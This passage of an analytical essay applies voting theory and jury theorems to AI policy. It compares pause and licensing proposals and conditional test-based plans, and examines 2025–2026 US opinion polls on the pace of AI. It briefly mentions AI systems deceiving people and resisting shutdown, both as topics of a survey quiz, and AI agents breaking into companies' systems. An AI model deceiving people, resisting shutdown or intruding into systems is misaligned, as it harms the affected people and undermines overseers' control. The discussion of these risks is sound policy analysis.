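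Much of this dispute is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that his proposal would gain only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from a forecasting model by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they are not fully independent. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which no waiting period of this length could provide.

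### What the word leaves open

The options "pause" and "licensing" overlap. A regulator can halt a project by refusing it a licence, as could happen under the MONITOR Act. The treaty would require a licence for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and ban larger runs, so a voter who wanted the treaty could sincerely choose either option.

A list of policies that treats "a pause" as a single option is also far from exhaustive. The table compares the proposals on five features. If each feature had only three possible settings, there would be 3⁵ = 243 different pauses, and a supporter of one could easily think another worse than no pause at all. One company can even appear both to support and to oppose "a pause". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes a call for a pause that Anthropic made in June 2026. Five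 months later, the company's chief executive rejected pausing and delayed a model by at least six weeks.

The condition for ending a pause matters as much as its length. The pause in the 2023 letter could end after a fixed period, like the Swiss halt on nuclear plants. The 2025 statement's condition of public support is more awkward for a jury theorem because, if voters decided whether to lift the prohibition, a large majority in favour would help to meet the condition for lifting it. The statement's other condition, scientific consensus on safety, does not have this problem.

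### What other countries do

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei gives a similar figure for the US lead, rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. A pause by one country is therefore a very different policy from a pause by both, although a ballot in either country might use the same words for the two policies.

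Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The comparison also fits countries if the winner of the race gains something. If Scher and colleagues are right that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its makers, a country gains nothing by racing while its rival stops. Two governments that believed this would mainly need to trust each other, which is why so much of the treaty is about tracking chips and inspecting data centres.

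Invented scores show how this affects a vote. Suppose a US pause is worth 90 points if China joins and 20 if it doesn't, while licensing is worth 60 either way. If there is a 50% chance that China joins, a pause is worth 55 on average, so licensing is better. But "pause if China joins, otherwise license" is worth 75 on average, and it does at least as well as either simple policy whether or not China joins.

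Lifland prefers to pause first. He thinks a pause would show China that the United States was serious. In his view, the US should then negotiate hard and resume development only if the talks failed, going as slowly as it safely could. On the invented scale, a pause that raised the chance of China joining from 50% to 80% would be worth 76 points even without the option to resume, slightly more than waiting for China. The correct option depends on how China would respond to each policy, and most voters have little evidence about that.

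### Nine plans from two findings

Tests create the same kind of condition. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme, ties a halt to tests for dangerous capabilities, and Amodei's fifth principle would let capability thresholds block a model whose safety had not kept up. Suppose a test has two possible results, "dangerous" and "not dangerous", and the government can respond to either by halting the project, licensing it or imposing no new rule. A complete plan names one response for each result, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 plans.

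| Response if dangerous | Halt if not dangerous | License if not dangerous | No new rule if not dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Always halt | Halt or license | Halt or no new rule |
| License | Stricter on safe models | Always license | License or no new rule |
| No new rule | Stricter on safe models | Stricter on safe models | Never act |

Three of the nine plans make no sense because they regulate safe models more strictly than dangerous ones. Another three give the same response whatever the tests show, and these are the only plans on a simple menu of "halt", "license" and "no new rule". The menu leaves out the three sensible plans that use the test results. If the response could also depend on whether China joins, there would be four combinations of findings and 3⁴ = 81 plans.

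Leaving out the conditional plans can make voters who agree on policy look divided. Suppose every voter wants to halt dangerous models and license the rest, but 45% expect the tests to find danger and 55% don't. On the simple menu, licensing would win 55 to 45, though the voters disagree only about what the tests will find. If the tests then found danger, the government would have a mandate for a policy that no voter wanted in that case.

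### Voting on the facts

One remedy is to let people vote on the facts and derive the policy from their answers. Suppose everyone accepts this rule: pause if licensing could not contain the next models and China would join the pause, and otherwise license. Officials could ask voters to choose between pausing and licensing, or they could ask them the two factual questions separately and apply the rule to the majority answers.

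The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose both conditions are true, and each voter is right about each one with probability 0.6, independently. A majority of a large electorate will answer yes to each question, so the rule leads to a pause. But only 36% of voters (0.6 × 0.6) answer yes to both, so licensing wins a direct vote with 64%. This is another case of the disjunction problem, since the direct vote combines three sets of answers into one option. If voters chose among all four sets under plurality rule, the correct set would win with 36%, against 24%, 24% and 16%.

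With 51 such voters, the probabilities of reaching the right policy are as follows.

| Conditions that are true | Direct vote | Vote on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Only one | above 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Neither | above 0.99 | 0.99 |

If each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true, the vote on the facts is right 93% of the time and the direct vote 75%. When licensing is the right choice, the direct vote does well mostly because it chooses licensing almost regardless of the facts. For the direct vote to choose a pause reliably when both conditions are true, each voter must be right about both more than half of the time. That requires a competence of about 0.71 on each question, while the vote on the facts requires only slightly more than 0.5.

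In *The Probability of Inconsistencies in Complex Collective Decisions* (2005), Christian List calculated how likely majorities are to contradict themselves in this way. As a group grows, the probability tends to 1 under some assumptions about the voters and to 0 under others. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz used Condorcet's theorem to compare the two methods in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006). They proved that voting on the facts is always the better way to reach the right answer for the right reasons. It is usually, but not always, the better way to reach the right answer regardless of the reasons.

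One exception is when the group is small and the conditions are rarely true together. With the 51 voters above, the direct vote is right more often if both conditions hold less than about 5% of the time and the other cases are equally common. Another exception is when most voters are wrong about one of the facts. Suppose licensing could not contain the next models and China would not join, but 55% of voters believe China would. The vote on the facts then leads to a pause. In a direct vote, only 33% would choose a pause (0.6 × 0.55), so licensing, the right policy under the rule, would win.

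### The rule that the facts need

Each of the 81 plans is a rule for turning answers to factual questions into a policy, so a vote on the facts doesn't settle which plan to follow. Lifland and Amodei could agree that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold and that China was willing to talk, but Lifland would still want to halt AI research and development in general, while Amodei's principles would block only that model. A vote on the rules would again have 81 options. A society could instead settle on a rule before voting on the facts, which would at least give the vote a standard to meet.

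The rule also has to cover cases where the facts remain uncertain. A government has to act before it knows them, and some mistakes cost more than others. In this illustration, the numbers are invented:

| Policy | Loss if licensing would be enough (70% likely) | Loss if it would not (30% likely) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Pause | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Licensing is more likely to be right, but pausing has the lower expected loss, 7 compared with 30. This is because a needless delay causes a loss of 10, while relying on a licence that fails causes a loss of 100. With these losses, pausing is better whenever the chance that licensing would fail is above one in eleven.

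The "correct option" can therefore mean the policy that will look best in hindsight or the one that is best given present evidence. If all voters believed the numbers in the table, they would choose licensing when asked which policy will probably turn out best, and a pause when asked what the government should do.

A fairly reliable vote on the facts might not settle the matter either. Suppose that a national vote finds that licensing would be enough, and that such votes are right 80% of the time, as was the earlier vote that depended on one institute's report. The chance that licensing is enough then rises from 70% to 90.3%. That is still below the ten in eleven, or 90.9%, that would justify licensing, so pausing remains slightly better.

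People who disagree about pausing would fill in the table differently. If a needless pause caused a loss of 50, because it delayed cures, pausing would have an expected loss of 35 and licensing would be the better choice. The table's figures also depend on a pause always preventing the harm. A pause by one country might not, but with the table's original numbers it would still be worthwhile if it succeeded a quarter of the time and did not make matters worse when it failed. Amodei fears that such a pause would make matters worse by letting an authoritarian state take the lead.

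A plan to halt only if tests show that licensing would not be enough could do better than either policy in the table, depending on how accurate the tests are. If they caught 90% of the cases in which licensing would fail, and gave a false alarm in 20% of the others, the expected loss would be 4.4. If they caught only 70%, the expected loss would be 10.4, and pausing without waiting for the tests would be better. With the same rate of false alarms, the tests would have to catch more than about 81% of the cases in which licensing would fail for the plan to do better than an immediate pause.

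*Coordinated Pausing* reports that 93% of 51 experts in one survey agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is broad support for a conditional plan, but it doesn't show that the tests are good enough for such a plan to work. Scher and colleagues doubt that they are, which is a large part of their case for stopping first.

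## Opinion polls that offer several AI policies

Opinion polls are the nearest thing to a plurality vote on AI policy. The pollster writes a list of answers and each respondent picks one, with little reason to vote tactically because no law depends directly on the count. In polls from 2025 and 2026, most Americans wanted AI development to be slower or more tightly controlled. How the pollster lists the cautious policies has much more effect on which of them comes first than on whether most people favor caution.

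### From "never" to "as quickly as possible"

The Future of Life Institute released a US survey in October 2025, the same month as its statement against superintelligence. According to the polling firm Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 adults answered online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Separate questions covered expert-level AI, which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental tasks.

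The table combines Bryson Gillette's figures with those in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The shares marked "about" come from subtracting the published figures.

| How should developers proceed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
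|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| A middle position, which the pollster calls "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| No clear answer | about 4% | about 4% |

The conditional answer wins both columns under plurality rule. For superhuman AI, it leads "never" by only four points, and sampling error in a poll of this size could easily produce a 3.5-point lead.

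Merging the answers can produce other headlines. The Future of Life Institute added the top two rows and reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, if ever. Its president, Max Tegmark, went further and said, according to the institute, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible", even the 11% who were happy with normal business processes and the 4% with no clear answer. An opponent of the institute could use the same method to say that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban.

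Splitting the conditional answer into two versions could change the winner. The answer leaves open who must confirm that the technology is safe, and respondents disagreed about who should make such decisions. Their top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. If the survey had offered one version with a regulator in charge and another with scientists in charge, "never" would have come first for superhuman AI unless more than 88% of the conditional answer's supporters had picked the same version. The median falls on the conditional answer in both columns and would still do so after such a split.

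The survey also asked about several approaches one at a time. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe had 64%. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, even though development can't be slow and paused at the same time. Heavy regulation was also the most popular approach among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, although 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

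Separate questions like these work like an approval ballot, so the answers show more about which policies people would accept than about which one they would choose. This may explain an apparent conflict with CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, since someone who would rather slow down can still accept a pause.

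### Too fast, too slow or about right

Three pollsters asked Americans in 2026 about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February and published their answers in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for *The Economist* in late spring. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that the AP-NORC poll discussed above surveyed 2,140 adults in September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

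| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The share for "too fast" is almost the same in each poll, but the shares for the other answers vary. Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 16% did. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everyone chose one of the three answers, and "about right" and "too slow" together had 35%, compared with 21% in Pew's. Opinion may have changed between February and September. A simpler possible explanation is that undecided people pick one of those two answers when "not sure" is not an easy choice.

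"Too fast" has more than half of the answers in every row, so it would still win if the other answers were merged. But it covers everything from a slightly slower pace to a permanent ban, and splitting it into separate options could make it lose. If its supporters divided evenly among "slow down", "pause" and "stop for good", each option would get 21% or 22%. "About right" would then win the AP-NORC poll with 27%, almost tie with those options in YouGov's poll and lose to them in Pew's.

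One answer has a similar lead in questions about regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 US adults who answered between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount, 8% said too much and 1% were not sure. In February and March, the figures had been 65%, 26%, 8% and 1%, mostly from the same people. Respondents were much less certain about who should regulate AI. In the spring round, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure.

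### When the leading answer changes

Another question in the Annenberg Public Policy Center poll has a different winner depending on how we group the answers. It asks what impact AI will have on the United States over the next ten years, which is a forecast and not a policy. These are the answers from February and March:

| Answer | Five answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7% | 17% |
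| Somewhat positive | 11% | (merged above) |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 32% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 42% |
| Very negative | 22% | (merged above) |
| Not sure | 9% | 9% |

(The merged positive share is 17% rather than 18% because of rounding.) With five answers, "equal" leads the next most common answer by ten points. Merging the same responses into three answers puts "negative" ten points ahead of "equal". The June and July answers show the same reversal, with a smaller lead of four points for "negative". The median is "equal" in both rounds, however we group the answers, because fewer than half of those with an opinion expect a negative impact and fewer than half expect a positive one.

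Offering a middle answer can also affect a poll's results. Gallup (2026) found that 52% of Americans think AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 39% think it does more harm. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% said that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Daily life and society as a whole are different subjects, so the answer options may not explain the whole difference.

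Polls from 2023 collected by AI Impacts, a research group, show a clearer reversal on policy. The polling company Public First found that 39% wanted AI development to continue at around the same pace, 33% wanted to slow it and 11% wanted to accelerate it. AI Impacts dates that survey to March 2023 and counts 2,052 responses. When the AI Policy Institute and YouGov asked people to choose between slowing down and going faster, 72% chose slowing down and 12% chose going faster. If everyone in the first poll who wanted the same pace had preferred slowing down to speeding up, support for slowing down would also have been 72% (33% + 39%). The exact match is luck, since the polls had different samples and wording, but removing a middle option can give the second-place option a large majority.

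In 2023, about 49% of respondents in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow, and 19% were uncertain. Pew offered nearly the same options in 2026, and the share choosing "too fast" was about 14 points higher. A forced choice between two answers would have hidden much of this change, because "slow down" was already far ahead.

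### Working back from shares to competence

A jury theorem predicts the result of a vote from the voters' competence. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, instead inferred competence from the result. If many equally competent voters choose independently, each option's share of the vote will be close to the probability that a voter chooses it. A result of 60 to 40 therefore means that competence is about 0.6 if the majority is right, or about 0.4 if it is wrong. Goodin and Estlund don't claim to know which, but they argue that choosing between two definite numbers is easier than asking in general whether voters are better than chance.

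With more than two options, competence equals the share of whichever option is correct. In Goodin and Estlund's example, four options get 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%, so competence is 0.40 if the winner is correct and at most 0.30 if it is not. In the survey on superhuman AI, competence is about 0.34 if the conditional answer is the right policy, 0.30 if "never" is right and 0.05 if "as quickly as possible" is right. The survey is consistent with all of these values, because it estimates how likely people are to pick each answer but doesn't show which answer is correct.

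To infer the correct option from the shares, we need a view about how competence varies between questions. Suppose that, on questions like the one in the poll, a competence of about 0.6 is four times as common as one of about 0.4. If the two options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, a 60% majority is then right with probability 4/5. Polling a million people instead of a thousand would give a more precise estimate of the 60% but would not raise this probability. In the earlier example of policies A, B and C, a lead of 20 votes was nearly conclusive only because the calculation assumed that voters favoured the correct policy.

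Goodin and Estlund suggest that people who generally trust others' judgment should find large majorities more persuasive than small ones. For a 70 to 30 result to be wrong, competence would have to be as low as 0.30, which may be hard to believe, whereas a 50.1 to 49.9 result would be wrong if competence were 0.499, which is easy to believe. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of Americans favoured strict regulation of AI in August 2026 and 25% favoured minimal regulation, which is almost exactly 70 to 30 if everyone else is left out. The options at 0.34 and 0.30 in the superhuman AI survey are much closer, so trusting others' judgment hardly helps in choosing between them.

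A small winning share can be stronger than it looks, though. Goodin and Estlund imagine eleven options, one with 12% and the rest with 8% each. If a run-off removed the losers one by one, and their supporters divided among the remaining options in proportion to those options' shares, the leader would win the last round 60% to 40%. By the same method, a 34% to 30% lead would become about 53% to 47%.

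But supporters of normal business processes are unlikely to divide that way between a permanent ban and a conditional one. If everyone who chose one of the looser answers moved to the conditional answer, it would beat "never" by 66 to 30, or 69 to 31 among people with a clear answer. So if the conditional answer is right, the same respondents would have a competence of 0.34 on the full menu and 0.69 in the final round.

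### What a steady lead is worth

"Too fast" led by at least 37 points in all three polls on the pace of AI, and "too little" regulation led by 46 points in the summer. Because these leads held across different pollsters, wordings and months, one badly designed set of answer options is unlikely to explain them. A single recent event can't explain them either, since Pew found 63% answering "too fast" in February, months before AI agents broke into companies' systems in July and AI executives called for a slowdown in September.

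Party loyalty alone does not explain the view that AI is developing too fast. Goodin and Estlund recommend being suspicious when votes divide along group lines, since a vote of 90 to 10 in a population that is 90% white and 10% black may only reflect race. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought that AI was developing too fast, according to Labow. The gap is large, but the two majorities would not agree if people were simply following their parties into opposite camps. Agreement between people who distrust each other's politicians and news channels is better evidence than agreement within one party.

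Even so, the two parties' voters have many sources in common. Goodin and Estlund give the example of the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which they say the US Senate passed by 98 to 2 in 1964. A competence of either 0.98 or 0.02 is hard to believe. More likely, the senators all relied on the same false account from President Johnson. Something similar could happen with AI even if nobody lied. Bryson Gillette found that Americans get their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Its respondents also all read the same description of superhuman AI, which mentioned enormous benefits, extreme risks and the possibility that machines would soon improve themselves. As with voters who all read one institute's report, interviewing more of them would not correct a mistake in what they had read.

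One possible check is whether people who know more are more likely to choose the leading answer. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 72% of those who scored highest on a 16-item quiz about what AI can already do chose "never" or "only after confirming that it is safe" for superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz included AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down, so it may partly measure how worried someone already is. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. They may understand the technology better, or they may have more to gain from it. Because the two measures of expertise give conflicting results, they don't settle which answer more competent people favour.

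Values and personal interests could also produce a steady lead. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many say the same about protecting workers. About half say so about innovation, and slightly fewer about competition with China. A truck driver they interviewed worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He has good reason to want slower development, but the theorem applies to his judgment of which policy is best by the standard on the ballot, and his own job may be only a small part of that.

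Shared values are less of a problem for someone who thinks that a society can set its own standard for good policy. On that view, the priorities in the AP-NORC poll help reveal the standard, but they don't show which policy would meet it. Licences, audits and pauses are all meant to keep AI under human control, and people who agree on that goal can make the same mistake about which of them would work.

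A rough calculation suggests how much weight a steady lead deserves. Suppose the public would favour slowing down in 90% of cases where it was right and 60% of cases where it was wrong. The second figure is high because people tend to be wary of unfamiliar technology. If slowing down was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the polls raise the probability that it is right from 50% to 60%. These figures are invented, and someone with more faith in public judgment would choose others. Whatever the figures, another poll with the same result would add very little, since it would measure the same public, with the same wariness and sources of information. The polls provide some evidence about the direction of policy but almost none about which instrument to use.

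### Polls after discussion

A Deliberative Poll questions people after they have read briefing materials and talked to each other, which might correct some errors in their first reactions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The Act regulates algorithms that make or support decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The organisers compared the participants with control groups of 273 and 67 people. Opinion on AI can change within months, and a control group helps to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the news. A month later, Stanford held a similar event on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India.

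Discussion may raise competence, as Estlund argued, but these events also give everyone the same briefing, so an error or omission in it would affect all of them. Because the US event took its proposals from one state's law, it was better suited to testing parts of that law than to finding out whether people would prefer a licence or a pause.

By the earlier approximation, for a group of only 202 independent voters to have a 95% chance of picking the correct option out of three, that option must lead two equal rivals by 11 to 12 percentage points. Organisers who wanted to rely on a plurality vote among several AI policies would need a larger group or a discussion that greatly increased support for the correct option.
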